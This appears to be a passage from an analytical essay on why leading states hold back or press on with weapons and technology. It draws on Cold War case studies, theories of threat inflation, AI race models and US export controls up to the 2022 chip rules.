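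The chiefs had a standard for such agreements. They did not want one that left the Soviet Union with an important technical advantage the United States could not overcome, unless there were compensating gains elsewhere. They judged that the treaty did not fully meet the first part and accepted it on the second, because it might slow the spread of nuclear weapons and ease tensions. In return they asked for four safeguards:

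- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations and following Soviet and Chinese work

Each safeguard changes a term in the test for holding back. Underground tests and active laboratories reduce *c*, because the country loses less ground while the treaty lasts. Readiness to resume testing limits how far *c* can grow after a violation, which is what had hurt the United States in 1961. Better detection reduces *e*. The safeguards made the existing lead count as enough without requiring the United States to extend it.

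Kennedy promised the safeguards in writing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The safeguards also had a drawback, because the United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,050 nuclear tests after the treaty, nearly all underground. Some of these tests developed the small warheads that were later mounted in groups on missiles. The Soviet Union also moved its tests underground. Some of them leaked radioactive material across its borders, but neither country resumed testing in the atmosphere. The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout but did rather little to slow the development of weapons.

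### Renouncing biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had spent a quarter of a century developing biological weapons. It had standardised several agents, and its field trials over the Pacific suggested that aircraft could spread them over very large areas. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States would not use them even in retaliation, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence.

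Nixon had no reliable estimate of the lead. The review before his decision found that American intelligence agencies knew very little about Soviet production or stocks of biological weapons, so *e* was enormous. Under worst-case planning, this would have been a strong reason to keep the weapons, and the Joint Chiefs did want to keep offensive research and some ability to produce agents. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and Nixon's science advisers disagreed with them.

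The winning argument was that the United States did not need to match the Soviet Union in this field. Biological agents act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread back to the country that uses them, so commanders had never worked out a convincing use for them. If an enemy attacked with disease, the United States could reply with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Some scientists added that American research was showing poorer countries how to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. On this view, further progress in biological weapons would undermine the American lead in other weapons.

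The argument for giving up biological weapons in 1969 was the same one the Oppenheimer committee had made in 1949 against developing the hydrogen bomb. The committee held that the United States could retaliate with its atomic stockpile if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, and in 1969 the argument was that nuclear weapons could serve the same purpose against a biological attack. The Joint Chiefs had found it intolerable in 1949 that the Soviet Union might have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not, but President Nixon accepted that risk with biological weapons.

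The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid a greatly expanded weapons programme. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected the plant, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat. They understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

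The United States gave up its biological weapons, the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale, and American intelligence missed most of it for some fifteen years. By the standard of keeping level in each type of weapon, this was about as bad a result as a leading country could fear. It is much less clear that the United States would have been better off keeping its own biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its weapons against the United States, as Nixon's reasoning predicted, but because they were secret, that reasoning was never tested in a crisis. An American arsenal probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme either. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a sham. If that belief was common, the United States gave up its weapons without providing much of the reassurance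 that restraint is supposed to give a rival.

### Multiple warheads

Nixon, by contrast, chose to deploy MIRVs, separately aimed warheads that several earlier forecasts had expected the Soviet Union to have sooner than it did. The American lead was large and fairly easy to see. The United States first flew its two MIRV missiles in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970, while the Soviet Union did not test a comparable system until 1973.

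Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, argued in 1969 that the United States could safely stop testing MIRVs if the Soviet Union did the same. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, also wanted to explore a ban. As with the hydrogen bomb, it was easiest to stop before the weapon worked. Radar and other sensors can detect a missile test, but a satellite can't see how many warheads are inside a missile in its silo. Once either country had finished testing, the other would have to assume that every suitable missile carried MIRVs. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

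The administration went ahead anyway. The main military reason was that MIRVs could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence, which American analysts had expected to grow very large. MIRVs also offset the Soviet Union's growing number of missiles without the expense of new American ones, and the Pentagon did not want to stop a nearly complete programme. Some officials, including Laird, believed or said that the Soviet Union was close to having MIRVs itself, which made the American lead look much shorter than it was.

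Soviet missile defences turned out to be small, and a 1972 treaty kept them small. This removed the main reason for MIRVs but did not stop their deployment, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the first half of the 1970s. The programme continued unchanged for new reasons, much as Carl Kaysen had noticed with the Minuteman in 1963.

The American lead in missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and each could carry more warheads, so the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBM warheads, which led to alarm about a "window of vulnerability". Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully.

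American MIRVs did not necessarily cause the Soviet ones. Soviet designers might have built them anyway, and a test ban might have failed because Moscow wanted to catch up first. But the administration gave up the only period when a ban would have been easy to verify, for an advantage that was most useful against a defence that never appeared. If the two countries had agreed to stop in 1969 and the Soviet Union had cheated, its first flight test would have revealed the violation, and the United States already had a flight-tested missile.

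### The nuclear reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991 George Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, end the round-the-clock alert of its bombers, and cancel the mobile version of the MX missile. Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond but did not wait for an answer.

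The United States was not ahead in the short-range nuclear weapons it gave up. Outside estimates suggested that the Soviet Union had at least twice as many warheads. But the American weapons were meant to counter a sudden Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which, as Bush said, was "no longer a realistic threat". The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, and the war against Iraq had just shown how much American conventional forces could do without nuclear weapons. The armed services were mostly glad to give up the short-range weapons, because army units spent time on nuclear artillery shells they never expected to fire, and nuclear weapons on ships made port visits difficult.

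Instability in the Soviet Union also made restraint more attractive. In August a group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the country was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. Bush's advisers wanted Moscow to gather them up, and thought it would do so faster if the United States acted first than if the two sides negotiated. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. By May 1992 Russia had removed the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics.

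Neither side could inspect the other's reductions, and American officials later doubted that Russia had destroyed everything it had promised to. Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. The withdrawal from the republics mattered most to Washington, however, and it happened quickly.

### What explains the restraint?

The table sets the five decisions against the likely explanations. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

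| | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Test ban, 1963 | Biological weapons, 1969 | MIRV, 1970 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Pressed on | Held back in part | Held back | Pressed on | Held back |
| US lead in that technology | Unknown | Ahead, except in the largest warheads | Unknown | About five years | Behind in numbers |
| Value of what was at stake, according to the military | High | Moderate | Some | High | Low |
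| Another weapon covered the risk | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival collapsing | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rival's compliance visible | Tests only | Yes | No | Tests only | Barely |
| Domestic pressure to hold back | Almost none | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

The Soviet collapse explains much of the 1991 decision but none of the others. Being able to see whether the other side complied explains the test ban well, and Kennedy had learned from the broken moratorium why that mattered. But the United States gave up biological weapons when it could see almost nothing of what the Soviet Union was doing, and it built MIRVs when a ban on testing them would have been easy to monitor. So a country that is ahead can hold back without being able to check on its rival, if it does not much care whether the rival has the weapon.

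Domestic pressure is a better predictor of restraint. Parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and in 1968 the army accidentally killed thousands of sheep in Utah with nerve gas, which drew attention to chemical and biological weapons. The hydrogen bomb decision was made in secret, with almost no pressure for restraint. But the Senate's lopsided vote did not stop MIRVs, and Bush acted in 1991 before anyone had forced him to. Pressure probably helped presidents who were already inclined to hold back.

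In all three cases of restraint, the United States still had another way to serve the same purpose, such as underground tests or nuclear retaliation. Having an alternative seems close to a necessary condition for restraint, but it can't be sufficient, because the United States also had alternatives to MIRVs, and at least arguably to the hydrogen bomb, and built both. In 1970, American submarines could have retaliated with one warhead on each missile, or with the simpler clusters some already carried.

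The remaining factor, the usefulness of the weapon, separates the cases best. The United States gave up weapons and tests whose limits it already knew. It had spent decades trying to find a role for germ weapons and nuclear artillery, and it could get most of what it wanted from underground tests. It pressed on with the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, which were new and promised a large military gain, and nobody could be sure what a rival would do with them. McNamara's ceiling on Minutemen also fits this pattern, since he had calculated that the next few hundred missiles would add little.

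Whether a weapon is useful is partly a matter of judgement, though. The Oppenheimer committee thought the Super would add little, and the Joint Chiefs thought in 1969 that biological weapons were worth keeping. In both cases the president had to decide whose judgement to accept. One of Truman's closest advisers, his defence secretary, wanted the Super, whereas Nixon's defence secretary wanted to get rid of biological weapons. With only five cases, all chosen because they are well known, it is impossible to say how much the outcomes depended on the weapon and how much on who took part in the decision.

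The size of the lead explains very little about when the United States pressed on and when it held back. Its clearest technical lead was in MIRVs, and it pressed on with them. It held back on biological weapons without knowing whether it was ahead, and on short-range nuclear weapons when it was behind. The overall lead in nuclear forces doesn't explain the decisions any better. That lead was enormous in 1950, when Truman pressed on, and had disappeared by most measures in 1991, when Bush held back.

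A lead did make one of these decisions easier. In 1958 Eisenhower's scientists recommended a halt partly because it would preserve an American advantage, and in 1963 McNamara used American superiority to reassure the Senate. In both cases the halt also applied to the Soviet Union. When restraint was unilateral, as in 1969 and at first in 1991, its supporters hardly mentioned being ahead and argued instead that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union kept the weapon.

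## Why strong states feel threatened: explanations from political science

Political scientists have several explanations for why a large lead may not make leaders feel safe. Some argue that strong states face real dangers that a lead doesn't remove. Others think that domestic politics or psychology makes leaders see more danger than there is.

### The security dilemma and misperception

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). States have no higher authority to protect them, so each arms for its own defence. Most weapons that can defend a country can also help it attack another, and no government can prove that it will still be peaceful in ten years. When one state arms, its neighbours arm too, and two countries that would both have accepted the status quo end up as rivals.

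In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis had already described how psychology makes this worse. Leaders know they mean no harm and assume their rival knows it too. When the rival responds to their weapons by building more of its own, they can think of no innocent reason for the buildup and conclude that the rival is hostile.

In the basic security dilemma, a state with a large lead has some reason to relax. Jervis argued that states cooperate more easily when being exploited would do them little harm, and a state that is far ahead can usually lose some of its lead without serious harm. He also thought the dilemma was milder where defence was easier than attack. By this reasoning, a leading state should need only a small lead in a defensive technology, but a large one in a technology where a slight advantage might let a rival strike first and win.

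Jervis later described a harsher version, the "deep" security dilemma, in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). Two states may both be willing to give up expansion and still find no arrangement that makes them both feel safe. For example, each may feel secure only if it has the larger army. Both have then set *M*, the required margin in the test for holding back, above zero. They can't both be ahead, so at most one can have the margin it requires.

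In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) examined the United States after the Cold War, when it had no rival of comparable strength, and argued that such dominance "magnifies the sense of threat". A country with interests everywhere can lose something almost anywhere, so it worries about disturbances that a smaller power would ignore. This worry may be justified, because the country has more to lose. But Jervis also thought that small threats look bigger once the largest ones have gone, because there is little left to compare them with.

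These ideas are hard to test because, as Jervis acknowledged, a frightened state and a greedy one may do the same things. According to some historians, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to increase the pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks like aggression. But Jervis thought Khrushchev's aims in Berlin were mainly to protect East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and those aims suggest fear. If the same crisis can count as either, depending on how far back the historian goes, few events could refute the theory.

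### Coalitions that trade support

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder compared Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and argued that great powers overexpand when domestic groups with narrow interests agree to support one another's programmes. In Germany before the First World War, for example, industrialists and the navy got battleships, which antagonised Britain, and landowners got tariffs on imported grain, which antagonised Russia.

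Suppose five groups share the cost of every programme equally. Each group has a favourite programme that costs 15, or 3 per group, and is worth 12 to that group and nothing to the others. None of the programmes is worth its cost to the country. But if three groups vote for one another's programmes, each of the three gains 12 and pays 9, while the other two pay 9 and gain nothing. The three groups then need a public justification for the spending. A foreign threat is often the best one available, and they may come to believe in it after years of repeating it.

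If Snyder is right, the size of the lead hardly affects the alarm. The alarm continues as long as the programmes depend on it, and it should be worse where a few concentrated interests run the country than where taxpayers can vote them out. This explanation fits imperial Germany better than the American missile build-up. If the Air Force and Navy had simply traded support in 1961, the Joint Chiefs would have endorsed both services' missile requests in full, but they cut both. An interest in weapons programmes also can't explain the State Department's high estimates of Soviet missiles.

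### Iraq and the failure of debate

Many scholars, including Snyder, expected open debate in a democracy to expose weak claims about foreign threats. Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) examines how debate failed to do so before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States was overwhelmingly stronger than Iraq, yet George W. Bush's administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq was too dangerous to leave alone.

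Kaufmann first points to the administration's control of secret intelligence, which let it choose what to release. Presidents also speak with more authority on foreign policy than their critics, and the press and the opposition mostly failed to challenge the president's claims while the public was still frightened by the attacks of September 2001. In September 2002, for instance, officials said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Government specialists who thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets could not easily reply, because most of the evidence was secret.

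On this view, a technological lead doesn't protect the public from alarm, because the people who can measure the lead also decide what the public hears. Secrecy can also make it harder for a president to calm the public, as when Eisenhower could not mention the U-2 photographs.

However, the belief that Iraq had banned weapons was older than Bush's campaign. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. The agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, reasoning that a country so good at concealment would leave little evidence. The failure of debate can therefore explain why the public accepted that the danger was urgent, but not why officials suspected Iraq. Kaufmann also studied only one debate, which he chose because it had failed, so his article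 can't show how often debate works.

### Biases that favour hawks

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007), and at greater length in a chapter of Thrall and Cramer's collection, that common errors of judgement mostly push leaders towards conflict. People tend to blame a rival's hostile acts on its character and their own on circumstances. They also value an offer less when it comes from the other side. Israeli Jews, for example, rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when researchers told them it was Palestinian. And people take risks to avoid losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of $890 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most choose the gamble, although its average loss is larger, at $900.

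A leading state that thinks of its whole lead as something it already owns would see any narrowing as a loss. It might then prefer a risky race to an agreement that was certain to shrink the lead slightly, and it might distrust the agreement even more if the rival had proposed it.

Kahneman and Renshon relied on laboratory studies of individuals and did not measure how much these errors affect governments. Some of the biases they list make a threat look smaller. Overconfidence, for instance, makes leaders more willing to fight partly by making the enemy look weak.

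The political scientist John Mueller suggested adding another bias to the list, a tendency to overestimate weak enemies. Kahneman and Renshon replied that they had no psychological explanation for it.

### Does feeling powerful make people feel threatened?

Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, proposes a psychological explanation for why strong states feel threatened. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and pay less attention to others, perhaps because they depend on others less. In international politics, Pomeroy argues, gut feeling tends to exaggerate danger because it draws on stereotypes, old suspicions and anger. Leaders who think their country is stronger should therefore see more threats. Arnold Wolfers similarly wrote in 1962 that some weak and exposed countries seemed to feel safer than the United States.

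In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some, chosen at random, read that their own country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of stopping the programme by attacking the nuclear sites. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of success.

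Pomeroy repeated the experiment in May 2024 with 1,434 American adults and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour, with a 5% chance of a successful attack. This time everyone read the same details about the neighbour's wealth, government and population, so that they would not imagine different kinds of country. The table includes these experiments and Pomeroy's other main evidence.

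| Evidence | Sample | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment in China, 2021 | 880 adults in Beijing | Much stronger than the neighbour, or about equal | Stronger group rated the threat 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Experiment in the US, 2024 | 1,434 adults | Much stronger than the neighbour, or much weaker | Stronger group rated hostile intent 0.24 higher on a seven-point scale |
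| Survey of Russian elites, 2020 | 245 people in Moscow | Greater or lesser sense that Russian power had grown | Those with a greater sense of power saw more threat from the US, NATO and Ukraine |
| US government documents, 1945–1988 | 300 volumes, 142 million words | Words for American strength, or for weakness | Words for strength were more closely associated with words for threat |

The experimental effects on perceived threat are small, at a fortieth of the scale in China and about a twenty-fifth in the United States. Power raised the Americans' support for attacking the neighbour much more, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In China, the effect on perceived threat was stronger among people who already believed that other countries had aggressive intentions towards China. This is some evidence for Pomeroy's explanation, because people who go by gut feeling should rely more on what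 they already believe.

The design has a problem, though, because the powerful groups also had a much better chance of a successful attack. Someone with a 90% chance of success has a good reason to favour attacking, and may then judge the neighbour more harshly to justify it. The same problem weakens the American evidence about gut feeling. Pomeroy measured gut feeling partly by asking whether it would be better to take risky military action now than to face possible losses later, but people who reasoned carefully would also agree more readily if the action was likely to work.

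The experiments can't show which group was wrong, either. Everyone read that the chance of attack was 10%, so the groups arguably should have judged the threat alike, but the weaker groups may have been too calm. Pomeroy uses "inflation" to mean more perceived threat than standard theories predict, and doesn't claim that the powerful were less accurate.

The Russian survey included people relevant to the question, such as officials, legislators and members of the security services. But the Kremlin was telling Russians that the country had grown stronger and that the West threatened it, so people who trusted the government would tend to believe both claims. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but this captures only part of that trust.

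The documents are the only evidence from inside a government. Pomeroy used a computer model of which words appear near each other, and found that words for American strength were more closely associated with words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility than words for American weakness were. But the strength words included "strong" and forms of "capable", which defence officials use constantly when they discuss threats, whether or not they feel threatened. The cause could also run the other way, since officials who feel threatened have a reason to assess their own strength.

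Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Pomeroy cites one in which people whose country was stronger saw less military threat, and another in which the military balance had no effect on support for aggression. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race to develop AI were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that losing a lead can be at least as dangerous as having one. It doesn't contradict Pomeroy, because people can take more risks without feeling more threatened.

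American history fits the theory only in part. McNamara kept his missile plans in 1961 after learning how far ahead the United States was, but the alarm over the "window of vulnerability" came after the American lead in missile launchers had disappeared. National estimates also go through drafts, meetings and dissents, which ought to limit the effect of any one person's gut feeling. Pomeroy's results make it plausible that a lead fails to reassure the people who have it, but they are much weaker evidence that feeling powerful caused any particular alarm.

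### When knowing more increases the danger

Leaders with better information about their rivals don't always make safer decisions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *x* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

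Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by half that amount, but it also makes the team's own AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay there and the risk of disaster is zero.
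- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/2, so weak teams take the most risk. The better team wins. Its capability averages 4/3 and its safety therefore averages 2/3, so the risk of disaster is 1/3, or 33%.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can afford a level of safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 it chooses *s* = 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or 42%.

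Information is dangerous in this model because close competitors learn from it that they are close. The model also gives the clearest reason to expect more restraint from a leader with a larger lead, since a leader that can see its lead uses it to improve safety. A leader that believes an inflated account of its rival will therefore take fewer precautions than its actual lead allows.

However, the result depends on the parameter values. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know every team's capability. The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that public information was safer than private information except when a small advantage nearly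 always decided the race.

In Armstrong's model the teams also choose only once, so they can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time. The firms can sometimes sustain a slower pace without outside enforcement, because each fears a disaster that would end its own profits. Hiding progress makes this harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can react. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that if firms doubt each other's rationality, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium. Ignorance may therefore be safer in a single all-or-nothing race, but a leader that wants its rival to slow down too needs to see what the rival is doing.

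### Inspections that expose a country to attack

A rival may have good reasons to hide its activities from a leading state. Inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating may also learn about bases, defences or a ruler's movements, which would help their own government attack. Coe and Vaynman show that two states can reach an arms control agreement only if some level of inspection is good enough to deter cheating and still safe enough for the inspected country.

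The following numbers are invented and simplify their model. Suppose a state gains 10 if it arms secretly and loses 10 if inspectors catch it, so a detection chance of at least 50% deters it. Keeping the agreement is worth 60 to the inspecting state, and attacking without having had inspectors in the country would be worth 48. Inspections also reveal information that makes attacking more valuable. If every ten percentage points of detection add 1.5 to that value, the inspecting state has no reason to attack until detection passes 80%, so any level between 50% and 80% will work. But if every ten points add 3, attacking becomes worthwhile above 40%, and no level of inspection can deter secret arming without also giving the inspecting state a reason to attack.

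This explains well why the naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, while the great powers never agreed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and newspapers could report a battleship under construction, but only inspectors could check that factories making civil aircraft weren't about to switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles after negotiators found less intrusive ways to check for them. One was a sensor at a Soviet factory that could tell whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

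In Iraq after 1991, Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting them would also have shown how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

The Iraqi case doesn't quite match the model, which assumes that both sides understand how dangerous the inspections are. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington mostly failed to see how dangerous the inspections looked to Saddam, a misperception of the kind Jervis described. They also chose which cases to test, although the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

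### Why false alarms are easier to remember

All these explanations assume that strong states see too much danger, and the best-known evidence for this comes from cases such as the missile gap. But people remember the missile gap because it was false. Suppose a government makes 100 estimates of foreign weapons, of which 40 are too high, 40 too low and 20 about right. If historians cover a quarter of the high estimates and a twentieth of the low ones, readers will know of ten overestimates and two underestimates. They will conclude that the government nearly always exaggerates, although it underestimates just as often.

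Overestimates of a rival are probably better remembered than underestimates. An overestimate that becomes an election issue or starts an expensive programme leaves someone to blame, while a rival's slow, undetected build-up may never become a public scandal. Wohlstetter showed that American analysts badly underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s, but few people outside the field know this. Underestimates are remembered when they end in a surprise attack such as Pearl Harbor. The United States made both kinds of error about Iraq. It underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq hid the programme's extent, and in 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had hidden programmes.

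A fair sample would begin with a list that researchers drew up without looking at the outcomes, such as every National Intelligence Estimate from several decades that forecast a foreign weapon. It would include forecasts in which analysts expected little and were right, as well as important weapons that nobody forecast. Researchers would compare each forecast with what the rival built, and separately with the evidence analysts had at the time. They would count a run of forecasts based on the same assumption as one judgement.

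Even this would show only whether the United States overestimates its rivals. To find out whether being ahead causes the overestimation, researchers would need the same records from countries that were behind, or from the same country before and after it gained a lead. To learn whether leads produce restraint, they would also need a list of the decisions in which a government considered holding back, including those made so quietly that no historian has written about them. Nobody seems to have assembled such records for several countries, and some of the governments would probably refuse to open their archives.

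### The case for never feeling secure

Some scholars think great powers are right to feel insecure. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no authority protects states from one another, that every great power can do others serious harm, and that no state can be sure what another will want in the future. A lead that is large enough today may be too small in twenty years, when the rival has grown richer or has a new ruler. A sensible state therefore keeps gaining power whenever it can do so without sacrificing too much. Supporters can add McNamara's argument that building too few weapons is a worse mistake than building too many.

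France after the First World War is a good example of a strong state that felt threatened. It had the strongest army in Europe in the 1920s, and many people in Britain and the United States thought it was unreasonable for France to demand so much protection from a disarmed Germany. Germany conquered France in 1940. Jervis notes that scholars have since changed their views of how unreasonable the French demands were.

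France was right to fear Germany, but a larger margin in weapons might not have saved it. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and it lost largely because of where and how it used them. Building more weapons can also set off a security dilemma, in which rivals feel threatened and arm in response.

A government that accepts Mearsheimer's argument can't honestly promise to hold back once its lead is safe, because it will almost never consider its lead safe. His main exception is nuclear superiority so complete that the leader could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. But his argument covers only the dangers that states pose to one another. If the technology itself could cause a disaster, as in Armstrong's model, a state that keeps racing to protect itself from its rivals may increase the total danger it faces.

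## Export controls: from a few generations ahead to the largest possible lead

A leading state can extend its lead by advancing faster or by using export controls to keep its technology from rivals. Under these controls, officials have to express the lead they want as a number, because exporters need to know which machines they may ship. Every sale to a rival reduces the lead by some amount, *c* in the earlier test, so a government that allows one is in effect judging that enough of its lead will remain. Unlike most judgements about a lead, these limits are public, and the American ones go back far enough to show how the standard changed.

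### Lead time and the Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) advised the Pentagon on how to control sales of technology to the Soviet bloc and China. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments who chaired its task force of experts from industry and government. The report defined the purpose of controls as protecting American lead time. It recommended that officials estimate this lead by looking at what the rival's factories could already make and how fast they were improving.

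The task force considered lead time "extremely perishable", because a leader has to work out each improvement unaided, while a follower can also use whatever spreads from the leader. If both countries were improving a technology in small steps, the gap would narrow with or without controls. On this reasoning, officials should hold a technology back until a transfer would save the follower little time, then release it. If Soviet engineers would need six years to match an American process on their own, selling it to them immediately would save them six years, but selling it four years later would save them only two. Breakthroughs called for a stricter rule, under which officials would refuse to release any key element.

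The task force worried much more about know-how than about finished goods. Its four subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with complete factories at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. They found that a buyer could rarely learn how to make a product by taking it apart. The task force therefore wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and to judge the rest by what the product itself could do for the buyer.

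It did not say how many years of lead were enough. A National Academy of Sciences panel later put the lead of the United States and its allies over the Soviet Union at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel estimated that controls cost the United States at least $9 billion a year, as *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* reports. The panel also cited Pentagon studies which found that, if the Soviet Union could obtain the controlled technology, its military would save up to $1 billion a year and the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match Soviet gains. If that spending is also annual, the controls came close to breaking even.

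### Computer limits that kept rising

In the 1990s the government limited exports of powerful computers based on their performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed an individual licence for computers above a certain MTOPS limit. The table shows the main changes to the limits for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

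| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months, at least as fast as ordinary chips were improving. Presidents of both parties deliberately raised it because a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop as the first personal computer that the government had classified as a weapon.

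Officials mainly argued that controls on such machines no longer worked, which is different from arguing that the American lead was safe. Manufacturers sold fast processors by the million, and a buyer could link many small computers together to do the work of a large one. Congress's auditors complained in 2001 that the administration had not properly assessed what rivals could do with the faster computers. So the rising limits show that the government was raising them after the market had moved, but not that it had decided how far ahead it needed to be. In 2006 the government replaced the MTOPS score with a different measure.

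### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a different standard in a speech published by the White House. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but that this no longer suited the times. For the most fundamental technologies, including the chips that process and store data, he said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

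The old standard set the required margin, *M*, at about two generations. As American companies moved from the tenth generation of a chip to the eleventh, a rival could move from the eighth to the ninth. The new standard sets no value for *M*, because a two-generation lead is not enough if a three-generation lead is possible. The only limit is what is "possible", and Sullivan didn't say how much harm to American companies or allies would make a larger lead not worth having.

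Sullivan, though, was talking about what to sell to rivals, not how fast the United States should develop its own technology. A government could use controls to gain the largest lead it can, then give up some of that lead to develop its own technology with more restraint. But this standard does not specify how large the lead must be before the government can do so.

### The chip rules of October 2022

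Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department issued rules that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from the equipment for making them. The rules scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored

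624 × 8 = 4,992.

Exporters needed a licence, which they would not normally get, for chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second.

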